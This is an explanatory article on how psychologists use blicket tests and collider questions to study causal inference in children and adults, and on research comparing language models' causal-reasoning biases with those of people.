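# Do language models reason about causes like human adults?

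## How psychologists test causal inference from ambiguous evidence

A blicket test is an experiment on causal learning. The experimenter shows the learner a box and a handful of objects, explains that some of the objects are "blickets" and that blickets make the box go, and then puts objects on the box, singly or together. Sometimes the box lights up and plays music, and sometimes it stays dark. The learner has to work out from these events which objects are blickets and by what rule they activate the box. "Blicket" is a nonsense word, so learners have no prior beliefs about blickets. The experimenter secretly controls the box from a distance, as Gopnik (2020) explains in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. This lets psychologists decide exactly what evidence each learner sees.

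Alison Gopnik and David Sobel, both developmental psychologists, published the first blicket study in 2000, and much of the early work showed that young children can infer causes from very few observations. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes a simple case. Children saw object A start the machine by itself, object B fail to start it, and then A and B start it together twice. They said that A was a blicket and B was not, even though B had been on the machine for two of the three activations.

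That evidence has one sensible interpretation. Later experiments used evidence with two, which children and adults interpret differently. Adults tend to assume that one cause is enough to produce the effect, while young children more readily accept that two causes must act together. Since 2025, several research teams have given such tasks to language models, and the teams disagree about whether the models answer as adults do. Much of the disagreement comes from details of the human experiments.

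### Rules, priors and overhypotheses

The machine may follow an OR rule ("disjunctive" in the literature), where any one blicket activates it, or an AND rule ("conjunctive"), where it takes two or more blickets together. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) gives everyday examples of both. A burglar alarm is an OR system because either an intruder or the wind can set it off. A microwave is an AND system because it runs only if someone has plugged it in and pressed the button.

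Studies define the AND rule in slightly different ways. Some require any two or more blickets to activate the machine, while others require all of them. The definitions are equivalent when there are exactly two blickets, but they differ when there are three, which changes what a careful learner should conclude about some of the objects.

Someone who understands microwaves also knows something about appliances in general, so if a new digital speaker stays silent, they will check both the power cord and the play button. Psychologists call this kind of general belief an overhypothesis. It is a belief about what kind of causal rule applies, and the learner carries it over from one set of objects to the next. It is more abstract than the belief that a particular block is a blicket, and it shapes how the learner interprets later evidence about other blocks.

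The prior is how probable a learner takes each hypothesis to be before seeing the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the learner updates these beliefs by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Suppose a learner thinks an OR rule is nine times as probable as an AND rule, then sees events that are three times as probable under AND. The learner should still favour OR by three to one. A learner who began with even odds and saw the same events should favour AND by three to one, so two learners can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

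Prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one causal rule. If the observations are equally probable under two rules, they don't change the odds between them, so the learner's answer depends entirely on what he or she believed beforehand. Psychologists therefore use ambiguous evidence to reveal assumptions that clear evidence would override.

"Bias" here means a systematic departure from a stated standard. The standard must be stated because it could be the rule that governs the machine, the answer that probability theory prescribes under given assumptions, or the answers of some other group of people. The disjunctive bias is the tendency to assume an OR rule even when the evidence supports an AND rule equally well or better.

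A language model is a program trained to predict text and cannot watch a box light up, so researchers describe the experiment in words. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a set of puzzles for training language models, each blicket problem lists several combinations of objects, each marked "on" or "off". The model must then label a new combination "on", "off" or "undetermined". *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the test into a text game. The model types commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, reads whether the machine lit up, and then answers true or false when asked if each object is a blicket.

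### Training events, then new objects

The experiment that most of the later work copies or adapts is the one by Lucas and colleagues. It has two phases. In the training phase the learner sees three objects, A, B and C, on the machine in six combinations. One group sees events that point to an OR rule and the other sees events that point to an AND rule:

| On the machine | OR training | AND training |
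|---|---|---|
| A | on | off |
| B | off | off |
| C | on | off |
| A and B | on | off |
| A and C | on | on |
| B and C | on | off |

Both groups should conclude that A and C are blickets and B is not, but they should infer different rules for the machine. AND training is inconsistent with a reliable OR machine, because A and C each fail to activate the machine alone but activate it together. A learner could keep the OR rule only by supposing that the machine sometimes malfunctions.

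Then the experimenter brings out three new objects, D, E and F, and everyone sees the same events on the same machine. In the first experiment, D goes on alone three times, then E goes on alone once, and the machine stays dark each time. Then D and F go on together twice, and the machine lights up. The experimenter asks whether each object is a blicket.

Suppose the learner assumes an OR rule. D did nothing alone, so D is no blicket, and neither is E. Something must have started the machine when D and F were on it, and only F is left. Now suppose an AND rule. D's failures alone are just what one would expect of a blicket without a partner, so they count for nothing. The machine started when D and F were together, so both are blickets. About E the learner cannot tell if the machine needs any two blickets, since nobody has tried E with a partner. (If the machine needs every blicket present,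 E is out, because D and F managed without it.)

F is therefore a blicket under either rule, so the question about F mostly checks that people were paying attention. The question about D shows which rule they assumed. Learners who say D is a blicket have assumed AND, and those who say it isn't have assumed OR. Putting F on the machine alone would settle which rule is correct, but the experimenter never does this, so the evidence remains ambiguous.

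The evidence is ambiguous only to someone who sees just the second phase. A learner who carries the rule over from AND training should say yes to D. Before running the study, Lucas and colleagues set out three possible results for children. The training might make no difference, which would suggest that overhypotheses of this kind develop later. Children might favour the OR rule whatever they had seen, as adults in earlier work had tended to, which would mean that the preference is in place by the age of four. Or they might follow the evidence in both groups, which would suggest that people learn the adult preference.

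### Three experiments with children and adults

Experiment 1 tested 32 children, most of them four years old, one at a time in their preschools. The adults were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, 88 with AND training and 55 with OR training, who watched during lectures and wrote down their answers. The results exclude five adults in the AND group who declined to answer questions. The experimenter told everyone that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, to encourage the AND rule by suggesting that it might take two blickets to have enough blicketness.

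After OR training, children and adults agreed that F was a blicket and that D and E were not. After AND training, however, 63% of the children called D a blicket on the first of two rounds, compared with 22% of the adults. Adults said yes to D somewhat more often after AND training than after OR training, but a clear majority still interpreted the new events as if one blicket were enough to produce the effect.

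The children's answers suggest that they were not simply saying yes to everything. They called E a blicket less often than D or F, and across the experiment they called F a blicket no more often than adults did. They called E a blicket more often than adults did (44% versus 5% in the first round), but that is a reasonable guess for someone who has accepted an AND rule, because four of the other five objects have turned out to be blickets and there is no evidence against E.

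Two other doubts were harder to dismiss. D had been on the machine during two activations and E during none, so a child who understood nothing about rules could have preferred D to E by association alone. The disagreement between children and adults might also have been about the meaning of "blicket". Adults may have seen that D and F worked together but felt that a blicket should work by itself.

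Experiment 2, with 74 children and 82 adults, addressed both. The experimenters added an event in which D, E and F went on the machine together and it lit up. The machine had then started on half of D's appearances and half of E's, so association alone gave no reason to prefer either. To discourage participants from saying yes too easily, the experimenters showed at the outset that blickets were rare, with one in a bucket and four non-blickets in another. They also added a baseline group that saw the D, E and F events without any training. Their most useful addition was to ask which of the objects should be used to make the machine turn on, a question that does not depend on the word "blicket".

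The gap between children and adults grew, with 92% of children and 25% of adults calling D a blicket after AND training. The children still called D a blicket more often than E (92% against 68%), which association cannot explain. To start the machine, 21 of the 25 children in the AND group chose several objects, and no child in the OR group did. Of the 28 adults in the AND group, 18 chose a single object, most often F.

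The choice of objects is better evidence than the answers about blickets, because it shows what people expected to happen. Nine of the 28 adults included D in their choice, so perhaps a third had learned the AND rule, slightly more than their answers about blickets suggest. Some may also have been unsure what "blicket" meant, since only 71% called F a blicket, although it is one under either rule. Still, most adults chose a single object after two rounds of evidence that one object would not be enough.

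Adults may expect this only of gadgets, or the noun may have misled them, since sorting things into blickets and non-blickets could suggest that each blicket has the power by itself. For Experiment 3, Lucas and colleagues replaced the blocks with flowers and the machine with a toy bear that sneezed. They made the invented word an adjective by speaking of "tulver flowers", which have tulverness inside them, and they ran only the AND training. None of the 27 adults called D a tulver flower, and 25 called F one.

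When asked which flowers to keep away from the bear, 21 of the 27 participants named only F. This is weaker evidence than the corresponding answer in Experiment 2, because someone who believed the AND rule could also have given it. If D and F must act together to cause a sneeze, removing F is enough to prevent it. The result therefore depends on the judgments about D, which make it unlikely that the preference is specific to machines.

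### From preschool to adolescence, and from Berkeley to Lima

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, tested the ages in between. They ran the procedure of Experiment 2 with 90 children aged six and seven, 90 aged nine to eleven and 86 aged twelve to fourteen, dividing each group among AND training, OR training and the baseline. They reused the data of Lucas and colleagues for the youngest and oldest learners, so the results for those two groups do not independently confirm the earlier finding.

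After AND training, 92% of four-year-olds called D a blicket, compared with 56% of six- and seven-year-olds, 60% of nine- to eleven-year-olds, 28% of twelve- to fourteen-year-olds and 25% of adults. The share fell mainly around the start of school and again around the start of adolescence. The first drop also appeared when people chose objects to start the machine, with 84% of four-year-olds picking several, compared with 53% of six- and seven-year-olds. The drop at adolescence was not statistically reliable on that measure, so only the blicket judgments support it.

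All these people lived in the United States, and many of the children came from university preschools or museums, where parents may well encourage scientific thinking. Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, gave the test in Lima to 90 children aged four and five from low-income neighbourhoods and to 145 undergraduates, calling the blickets "flipos". Some cross-cultural psychologists hold that people in the United States look for a single focal cause more than most others do, and that people in some South American cultures attend more to how things act together. If this cultural difference explained the adult preference for one cause, the preference should have been weaker among the Peruvian adults.

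After AND training, 87% of the Peruvian children called D a flipo, compared with 10% of the adults. In a further experiment, Wente and colleagues tested 200 American children: 96 attended Head Start, a preschool programme for families below the poverty line, and 104 attended private preschools. The table shows the share of each group who called D a blicket or a flipo.

| Learners | Study | AND training | OR training | No training |
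|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children | Lucas and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 92% | 32% | 42% |
| US adults | Lucas and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| Peruvian children | Wente and colleagues | 87% | 27% | 60% |
| Peruvian adults | Wente and colleagues | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| US children, private preschools | Wente and colleagues | 80% | 17% | not tested |
| US children, Head Start | Wente and colleagues | 73% | 47% | not tested |

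The evidence from children looks solid, except that the Head Start children did not reliably distinguish D from E after AND training. A general tendency to say yes may therefore explain part of their 73%. However, they chose several objects more often after AND training than after OR training, as the other American children did.

The Peruvian adults' 10% is harder to interpret than it looks. Even in the training phase, where the evidence for an AND rule was plain, they called A a flipo only about 28% of the time and C about 20%. After OR training, the figure for both was 93%. Either they resisted the AND rule from the start, or they used the word "flipo" only for things that work alone. In the second case, their answers about D reveal little about the rule they assumed. Asking them to start the machine would have helped distinguish these explanations, as it did in Berkeley, but Spanish requires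 a singular or plural "which", and either form would have revealed whether to choose one object or several. Wente and colleagues instead asked what one should do or use to start the machine, a question that anyone can answer correctly by putting every object on it. They judged the replies not comparable and left them out of the analysis, though they mention that 44% of Peruvian adults chose several objects, against 23% of American adults.

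The case that adults prefer single causes therefore rests mainly on the American experiments, with Peru as support. All of these samples came from industrial cities, as the team points out, and nobody had tried the test in farming or foraging communities. The adults also watched passively, with no control over what they saw. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) stress this feature of earlier demonstrations in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, and they found that adults who ran their own tests did substantially better with AND rules.

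### Flatter priors or a wider search

Psychologists have offered two explanations for the difference between children and adults, and both may be true. The first is that adults know more. They have met many causal systems in which one cause was enough, so their prior for an OR rule is high and a few contrary events do not overturn it. Children have seen less, so their priors are flatter (the hypotheses start out closer to equally probable) and the same events change their beliefs more. A Bayesian model that Lucas and colleagues fitted to the answers is consistent with this explanation. The second explanation is that adults and children search for hypotheses differently. No learner can consider every possibility, and adults may make only small changes to what they already believe, while children may jump to distant and unusual ideas on slight evidence. Computer scientists call these low- and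 high-temperature search, and they call a search that starts hot and gradually cools "simulated annealing". On this view, a learner's search cools in roughly the same way as they grow up.

The baseline group should help, since its members saw no training and could rely only on what they already assumed. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas (2015), in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)*, argue that children and adults both began by preferring the OR rule and that children were just more willing to give it up, which would favour the search account. The judgments about D fit this argument less well. Without training, 42% of American children and 8% of American adults called D a blicket, and in Peru the figures were 60% and 12%. Children may have leaned towards OR at the start, but much less than adults did, as one would expect if their priors were flatter.

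An experiment outside the blicket test points the other way. Gopnik and colleagues also asked people to explain why dolls played on some toys and avoided others, when the cause could be the doll's character or the situation. When the evidence fit both causes, twelve- to fourteen-year-olds strongly preferred character, much as adults did. But when the evidence favoured the situation, they switched to it more readily than either adults or six-year-olds. If accumulated knowledge alone explained the age differences, the adolescents should have switched less readily than the six-year-olds. For the blicket test itself, Lucas and colleagues concluded that explanations based on accumulated knowledge and on search temperature make almost identical predictions, and that their data could not decide between them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track how beliefs change from one event to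 the next, because a learner who searches at high temperature gives less weight to each observation and drops good hypotheses as easily as bad ones.

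## The case that models share the adult preference for single causes

Language models learn mostly from text that adults wrote, so they may have absorbed adult habits of causal reasoning. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this idea in 2025. In a game where each model ran its own tests, the models of the time were reliable with OR rules and much less so with AND rules. Most of them also interpreted ambiguous evidence as adults do, a finding that comes mainly from a written version of Lucas and colleagues' experiment.

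### A blicket test played in text

The game puts the model in a room with a machine and either four or eight numbered objects, two of which are blickets. Most of the objects start on the floor. At each step the model can put one object on the machine or take one off. It can stop at any time, and the game ends after at most 32 steps. The model then receives the full record of its moves and their results and answers the true-or-false question about each object. It doesn't have to state the rule, so a mistaken belief about the rule shows only in wrong answers about objects.

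GX-Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2024 versions), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (as of late March 2025), and three smaller models that anyone can download, QwQ and two sizes of Gemma 3. R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

For the other models, the team tried four styles of prompt. In the default style, they asked the model only for a command. In ReAct, they asked it to reason briefly and plan first, and in Reflexion, they asked it to reflect on its plan and look for problems. In the chain-of-thought style, they asked for every intermediate step. They used each style for both the moves and the final answers.

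The team also wrote three system messages, which are instructions given to a model before the game begins. The first explains the task in plain words. The second adds that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, the phrase Lucas and colleagues had used to encourage an AND interpretation. The third keeps that phrase and adds a mathematical definition: an object is a blicket if its state and the machine's state are not statistically independent. This definition addresses a doubt about the human experiments, where some adults may have thought that a blicket should work by itself. Under the definition, both objects in an AND pair are blickets, because the light never comes on without both of them.

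Two simple programs played the same game for comparison. One moved objects at random and guessed the answers, so it had one chance in 16 of a perfect score with four objects and one in 256 with eight. The other calculated the most informative move at each step, and its results serve as an approximate upper limit on performance.

The second program starts with a list of every hypothesis it allows. With eight objects, there are 256 ways to choose which ones are blickets, and each can go with an OR rule or an AND rule, which makes 512 hypotheses. The program treats them as equally probable and removes any that an event contradicts. Information gain measures its progress in bits. Each bit halves the list, so it takes nine bits to get from 512 hypotheses to one.

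Suppose the first move puts a single object on an empty machine. About a quarter of the hypotheses predict that the light will come on, and nearly all of these are OR hypotheses in which that object is a blicket. If the light comes on, the program rules out three quarters of the hypotheses and gains two bits of information. If the light stays off, it rules out only a quarter and gains about 0.4 bits. Weighting each gain by its probability gives an expected gain of about 0.8 bits. The program repeats this calculation for every possible move and chooses the one with the highest expected gain.

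It identified the blickets in every game, under both rules. GX-Chen and colleagues rely heavily on this result. If a perfect score is possible under an AND rule within 32 steps, a model that scores worse under the same conditions has either chosen poor tests or drawn poor conclusions from them.

### Lower accuracy and weaker tests under AND rules

The models scored lower with eight objects than with four, and lower with AND rules than with OR rules. The gap between the rules remained in the main comparison, which used the combination of prompt and system message that worked best for each model. The gap appeared in large and small models, from several developers, and across the prompting styles, so one poor choice of wording cannot explain it.

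The drop from four objects to eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because a game counts as correct only if every answer is right. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get a perfect score in 66% of four-object games but only 43% of eight-object games. This problem doesn't affect the gap between OR and AND rules, because the number of questions is the same for both.

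Some of the wrong answers came from poor evidence. The table shows the average number of false hypotheses each player had eliminated by the end of an eight-object game.

| Player | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gain program | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| Random program | 94.4% | 87.7% |

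These percentages overstate how well the players did, because there are so many hypotheses to eliminate. GPT-4o eliminated 92.4% under AND rules, which left about 39 false hypotheses when it stopped. DeepSeek-R1 had about 64 left, roughly as many as the program that moved objects at random, and GPT-4o mini did worse than that program under both rules.

The random program has no preference for either rule but also eliminated less under AND, so some of the gap in exploration must come from the game itself. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and perfect play as 1. On this scale, GPT-4o fell from 0.98 under OR to 0.38 under AND, while DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 0.58 to 0.47. GPT-4o mini scored higher under AND, and scores varied so much from game to game that only GPT-4o's drop looks substantial. The information-gain program needed slightly fewer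 steps under AND rules (12.7 on average, against 14.6). AND games are thus harder for a careless player but not for an expert, and the exploration scores alone don't show whether a model prefers OR rules or is just careless.

Models that learned more from their tests tended to answer more accurately. GX-Chen and colleagues compared four possible predictors of accuracy across combinations of model, prompt and rule in the eight-object game, and total information gain had the strongest correlation with accuracy. The number of different arrangements a model tried was a weaker predictor. Models that used more steps did worse, which they take as a hint that models have some sense of when they have seen enough. Longer answers also went with lower accuracy, though a confusing record could easily cause both. The correlation with information gain may not mean that better tests led to better answers,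 because the calculation pools OR and AND games. Anything that lowers both information gain and accuracy under AND rules would raise the correlation.

GX-Chen and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. With eight objects and an AND rule, the models eliminated hypotheses more slowly at higher settings than at lower ones. The researchers suggest that training may have fitted these models too closely to tasks with checkable answers, or that longer reasoning may strengthen an existing preference for OR rules, but they tested neither explanation. In 2026, Samiei and colleagues found that GPT-5 fully solved 22 of 24 AND games with four objects, compared with all 24 OR games, so reasoning models in general are unlikely to have this problem.

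A model may also explore badly because it keeps running tests it expects to confirm its current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a follow-up on confirmation bias, adapts the blicket game to measure this. The model alternates between guesses and tests for 45 turns, and the score compares tests that are incompatible with its guess to compatible ones. This version also adds an XOR (exclusive or) rule to the usual two.

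### Wrong answers from sufficient evidence

To separate the models' choice of tests from their conclusions, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same ready-made records of eight-object games. The records came from GPT-4o, the random program, a program that favoured the objects it had moved least, and the information-gain program. The information-gain program produced the best records, with tests that rule out all but one of the 512 hypotheses.

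Under AND rules, every model answered more accurately from the ideal records than from GPT-4o's, so poor testing had lowered their accuracy. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse with AND rules than with OR rules, even though the records were complete for both.

GPT-4o's errors on complete records are the strongest evidence in the study that some models misinterpret evidence under AND rules. A learner with a high prior for OR rules gives OR answers when the evidence is incomplete, but once the evidence has eliminated every OR hypothesis, Bayes' rule leads that learner to the AND answer, however high the prior was. The errors must therefore have another source, such as misreading the record.

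A transcript from the study shows an error of this kind. The blickets were objects 2 and 5, under an AND rule, and the question was about object 5. GPT-4o correctly noted that object 5 had failed to light the machine alone and that the two objects had lit it together. It then wrote that object 2 had lit the machine by itself, which had not happened, and concluded from this that object 2 was the only cause. DeepSeek-R1 made a different mistake in a game where the blickets were 5 and 7. By its own account, the light had come on when object 7 was added to a group of other objects, gone off when 7 was removed and come on again when 7 was put back. This left open whether 7 needed another object, since R1 had not seen 7 on the machine by itself. R1 nevertheless concluded that 7 was probably acting alone, favouring a single cause much as the adults in Berkeley did. GX-Chen and colleagues warn against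 reading too much into such text, because a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer.

The system messages also mention only "some hidden rule", without listing the options. The information-gain program considers only OR and AND rules, so its records are enough to identify the rule only for a player who does the same. A model that seriously considered other rules would have had some reason for doubt even after an ideal record. R1's near-perfect score suggests that this was not a major obstacle. In a further experiment, the team had a model list OR and AND hypotheses and try to eliminate them, and the gap between the rules closed.

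### The adult answer to an ambiguous question

A model that is less accurate on AND rules than on OR rules does not necessarily reason like an adult, since it could have trouble with AND rules for reasons that adults don't share. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore turned the second experiment by Lucas and colleagues into a transcript. The model first reads a training phase, in which three objects go on and off the machine and the results fit only an OR rule, only an AND rule, or both. The transcript then describes a new room with the same machine and three new objects, labeled A, B and C, which correspond to D, E and F in the original experiment.

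The events match those that the children and adults saw, in which D and E fail alone and the light comes on once D and F are together. The one difference is that D fails a fourth time, because the game moves one object at a time and D sits on the machine alone until F is added. If the machine is reliable, the extra failure adds no information.

The model must then say whether D is a blicket. As in the original study, "true" implies an AND rule and "false" implies an OR rule, and GX-Chen and colleagues measure the share of "true" answers. In the original study, 92% of the four-year-olds and 25% of the adults called D a blicket after AND training. The models generally answered more like the adults and tended to treat one blicket as enough, even after AND training.

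The team presents the models' results in a chart and describes the pattern without stating figures. The finding is therefore about which group most models resemble, and it doesn't establish a close match to the adults' 25%. That 25% is also imprecise, because it represents seven of 28 adults and has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 43%.

"Adult-like" here means closer to a group of undergraduates than to a group of preschoolers. Gopnik and colleagues, from whom the team took the human data, found almost the same share (28%) among twelve- to fourteen-year-olds as among the adults, so a model that matched the adults would match young adolescents equally well. The finding that adults tend to reject D is fairly safe, though, because every other group of adults who took a version of this test also mostly rejected it.

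The people watched somebody put blocks on a real machine, and the models read a transcript. Some of the differences strengthen the case for a shared preference. The adults had to remember what they had seen, so forgetting might explain some of their answers, but it cannot explain the models' answers because the transcript showed them every event. Lucas and colleagues also first showed people that blickets were rare, which should have discouraged them from calling D a blicket. The system messages contain no such hint, and most models rejected D anyway. On the other hand, people saw two rounds of training, and the published transcript contains one. A learner with the same prior as an adult, but half the evidence for an AND rule, should be slower to abandon the OR rule.

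A bigger concern is that the transcript ends by telling the model to output "true" or "false" directly. Reasoning models such as R1 still think first, but a model like GPT-4o has to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. The adults faced no such restriction. In the main game, the gap between the rules remained when prompts asked for reasoning, so quick answers are probably not the whole explanation. But the transcript is a different task, and a model that could first write out a comparison of the new events with the training might well have applied the AND rule.

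The comparison also depends on one true-or-false item, the question about D. Lucas and colleagues used the answers about E and F as checks. GX-Chen and colleagues describe questions about all three new objects but compare models with people only on D. A model would match adults on D without inferring anything about the rule if it answered "false" for any object that had failed alone, or if it simply favoured the word "false". The answers about F would reveal a model that always answers "false", but not one that has only learned to reject objects that fail alone, because F was never on the machine alone.

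Lucas and colleagues better separated the rule people had learned from how they used the word "blicket" by asking what they would use to start the machine. The written version omits this question. A model that said D was not a blicket but put D and F on the machine together would have learned the AND rule and used the word differently.

It would also help to know whether the models judged the two working objects in the training to be blickets. If a model said they were not, it never accepted the AND rule and had nothing to apply to the next set of objects. If it said they were and then rejected D, it learned the rule for the first set but did not apply it to the next. The same question arose with the Peruvian adults, and their training answers showed that most had rejected the objects from the start.

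### Children explore both machines for about as long

In the remaining comparison, the models choose their own tests, as in the main game, but with three objects. The children's data come from *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), in which 85 children aged four and five played with an on-screen blicket machine at a science museum. The children played for as long as they wanted, dragging objects onto the machine and pressing a check mark to see if it would light up.

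The children averaged about 12.4 checks both when the machine followed an OR rule and when it followed an AND rule. The language models took fewer steps and tried fewer combinations under OR rules than under AND rules. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' exploration, unlike the children's, depends on the rule, and attribute this to the models' bias.

The children's average doesn't show some of the variation in their results. Before they played, every child watched videos of two other machines. Some children saw one machine that followed an OR rule and one that followed an AND rule, while the rest saw ambiguous events.

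| What the children had seen | Checks, AND machine | Checks, OR machine | Combinations, AND machine | Combinations, OR machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine of each kind | 12.7 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ambiguous events | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The difference between the machines went in opposite directions in the two groups of children, so it cancelled out in the average. The children who saw ambiguous events are probably the fairer comparison, because the models had seen no demonstration of either rule. These children also made fewer checks with an OR machine. With 20 children on each machine and large differences between individuals, this could easily be chance, but there are also too few data to show that children explore both machines equally. The number of combinations barely changed with the rule in either group, so it is better evidence that children differ from the models.

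Exploring longer under an AND rule is also doubtful evidence of bias. Kosoy and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner playing the same game would also need more tests when the rule was AND. They attribute this to the number of possibilities. With three objects, there are seven distinct OR machines but only four AND machines, because an AND machine needs at least two blickets. A model that spends longer on AND machines could therefore be responding sensibly to the evidence.

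The children experimented inefficiently. Only 71% of those who had seen both kinds of machine, and 32% of the others, collected enough evidence to identify the blickets. They repeated combinations, and about two thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, as if the order might matter. Kosoy and colleagues suspect that the children were testing many more ideas than OR and AND, which would explain why the machine's rule made little difference to how long they played.

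Kosoy and colleagues tested no adults, so this comparison can show that models explore differently from children but not that they explore like adults. Samiei and colleagues later found that adults also run more tests under AND rules, but both a biased learner and an ideal one would be expected to do that. The judgments about D, the other comparison with people, are better evidence for an adult-like preference.

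GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models inherited the preference from people, through their training text, the human instructions used to fine-tune them or the human preferences that shaped their answers. They call this speculation and ask for research into whether human-written training text causes the bias. None of their experiments varied a model's training. They also caution that similar behaviour in people and models does not imply the same internal mechanism.

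## The case that models follow stated causes more strictly than adults

If models pick up habits of causal reasoning from human text, as GX-Chen and colleagues suggest, they should share other causal biases that psychologists have found in adults. Hanna Dettki of New York University, working with Bob Rehder, Charley Wu and Brenden Lake, has tested models for two of these biases since 2025. Most of the models showed little sign of either. They based their answers closely on the causes named in the question, while adults answered as if other causes might also be involved.

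### Two causes of wet grass

Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each make the grass wet, and the sprinkler runs on a timer whatever the weather. A causal diagram would have an arrow from each cause to the wet grass. Statisticians call this structure a collider because the two arrows meet at the same effect.

Someone who finds the grass wet should think it more probable than before that it rained, and also more probable that the sprinkler ran. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran overnight, they should lower their belief in rain, since the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet grass. This is called explaining away. If they learn instead that the sprinkler was off, they should raise their belief in rain, because something else must have wet the grass, an inference psychologists call augmentation.

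Now suppose that the person hasn't seen the grass. Learning that the sprinkler ran should not change their belief in rain, because the timer doesn't depend on the weather. If it does, they have committed a Markov violation. This is a mistake only if the diagram is right. Dettki's master's thesis, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (2025), gives the example of a sprinkler that switches off when it rains. The two causes are then linked, so learning about one gives information about the other.

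Explaining away also depends on how the causes combine. It occurs under an OR rule, where either cause is enough to produce the effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on causal beliefs, gives the example of a university that admits students for their ability or their parents' wealth. Among admitted students, learning that one has wealthy parents makes high ability less probable, even if ability and wealth are unrelated among applicants. If admission required both, every admitted student would have high ability, so learning that a student's parents are wealthy would not change its probability.

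### Eleven questions without a correct number

The human data come from Rehder and Waldmann's *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017). Dettki and her co-authors use the part of the study in which 48 New York University undergraduates read about a collider in sociology, economics or the weather. The sociology story stated, for example, that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socioeconomic mobility. Rehder and Waldmann chose fields that students were unlikely to know well and varied the direction of the claims, so that some students read that high urbanization causes *low* mobility. They found no significant effect of field or direction.

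The students learned the story and took a test on it. They then answered 11 questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100, with a diagram of the collider still on the screen. Three questions were about the probability of the effect, given which causes were present. Two were about the probability of one cause when the students knew whether the other cause was present but not whether the effect was. The other six were about the probability of one cause when the students knew whether the effect was present.

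None of these questions has a single correct answer, because the story leaves out how common each cause is and how reliably it works. Other tests of causal reasoning in models, such as the CLadder benchmark, supply all the probabilities and check whether the model calculates the answer correctly. Dettki and her co-authors wanted to know what people and models assume when the probabilities are missing. Ambiguous evidence in a blicket test serves the same purpose.

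Some patterns should hold whatever probabilities a person assumes. The effect should be more probable when more causes are present, and the students followed this pattern. When nothing is known about the effect, the state of one cause should make no difference to belief in the other, but the students judged a cause more probable when the other was present. When the effect is present, belief in one cause should be lower if the other is present than if it is absent. The students followed this pattern only weakly.

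Dettki and her co-authors measure the last two patterns as differences in probability. The explaining-away score applies when the effect is present. It is the probability that a person or model gives to one cause when the other cause is absent, minus the probability when the other cause is present. The Markov score is the size of the same difference when the effect is unknown, and it should be zero. The students' explaining-away score was about 0.1, or ten points on the slider.

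### Four models, then more than twenty

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues put the 11 questions to four models from 2023 and 2024. Each prompt contained the whole story and one question, and the model had to reply with just a number. The table shows how the models' answers about one cause changed, and how closely the order of each model's answers matched that of the students' (a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match).

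| Model | Effect of the other cause when the outcome is unknown | Explaining away | Augmentation | Rank correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | clear | under 2 points | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Opus | none | reversed | strong | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | none | weak | strong | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | larger than in students | reversed | under 2 points | 0.39 |

Three of the four models treated the causes as independent, answering about 50 whether the other cause was present or absent. This is a fairly easy test, because 50 is also a natural answer when nothing indicates how common the cause is. But the students had no better information, and the other cause still influenced their answers.

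The results on explaining away are less clear. "Reversed" means that learning of the second cause made the model more confident in the first. No model clearly showed both explaining away and augmentation. Explaining-away scores are therefore hard to compare, because the score adds the two effects together. A model with strong augmentation can score well even if learning of one cause never lowers its confidence in the other.

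Results for individual models also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft by Dettki, Lake and colleagues reported that Gemini Pro failed to explain away and violated independence even more than the students did, and that Claude 3 Opus did explain away. The published version reports nearly the opposite for each model. The example prompts differ, with the draft contrasting high urbanization with low and the published paper contrasting it with normal. The model version may have changed too, since the draft identifies its Google model only as "Gemini-Pro". Whatever the reason, a result that holds across many models deserves more trust than a result for one model.

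In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models. Most had much higher explaining-away scores than the students and Markov scores close to zero. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, a short workshop paper from the same project, Dettki (2025) reports that 27 of 30 "agents" had a positive explaining-away score and 24 scored higher than the students, whose score she puts at 0.09. When the agents answered directly, eight had a Markov score above her threshold of 0.05. She counts each reasoning setting of a GPT-5 model as a separate agent, so these are not 30 independent models.

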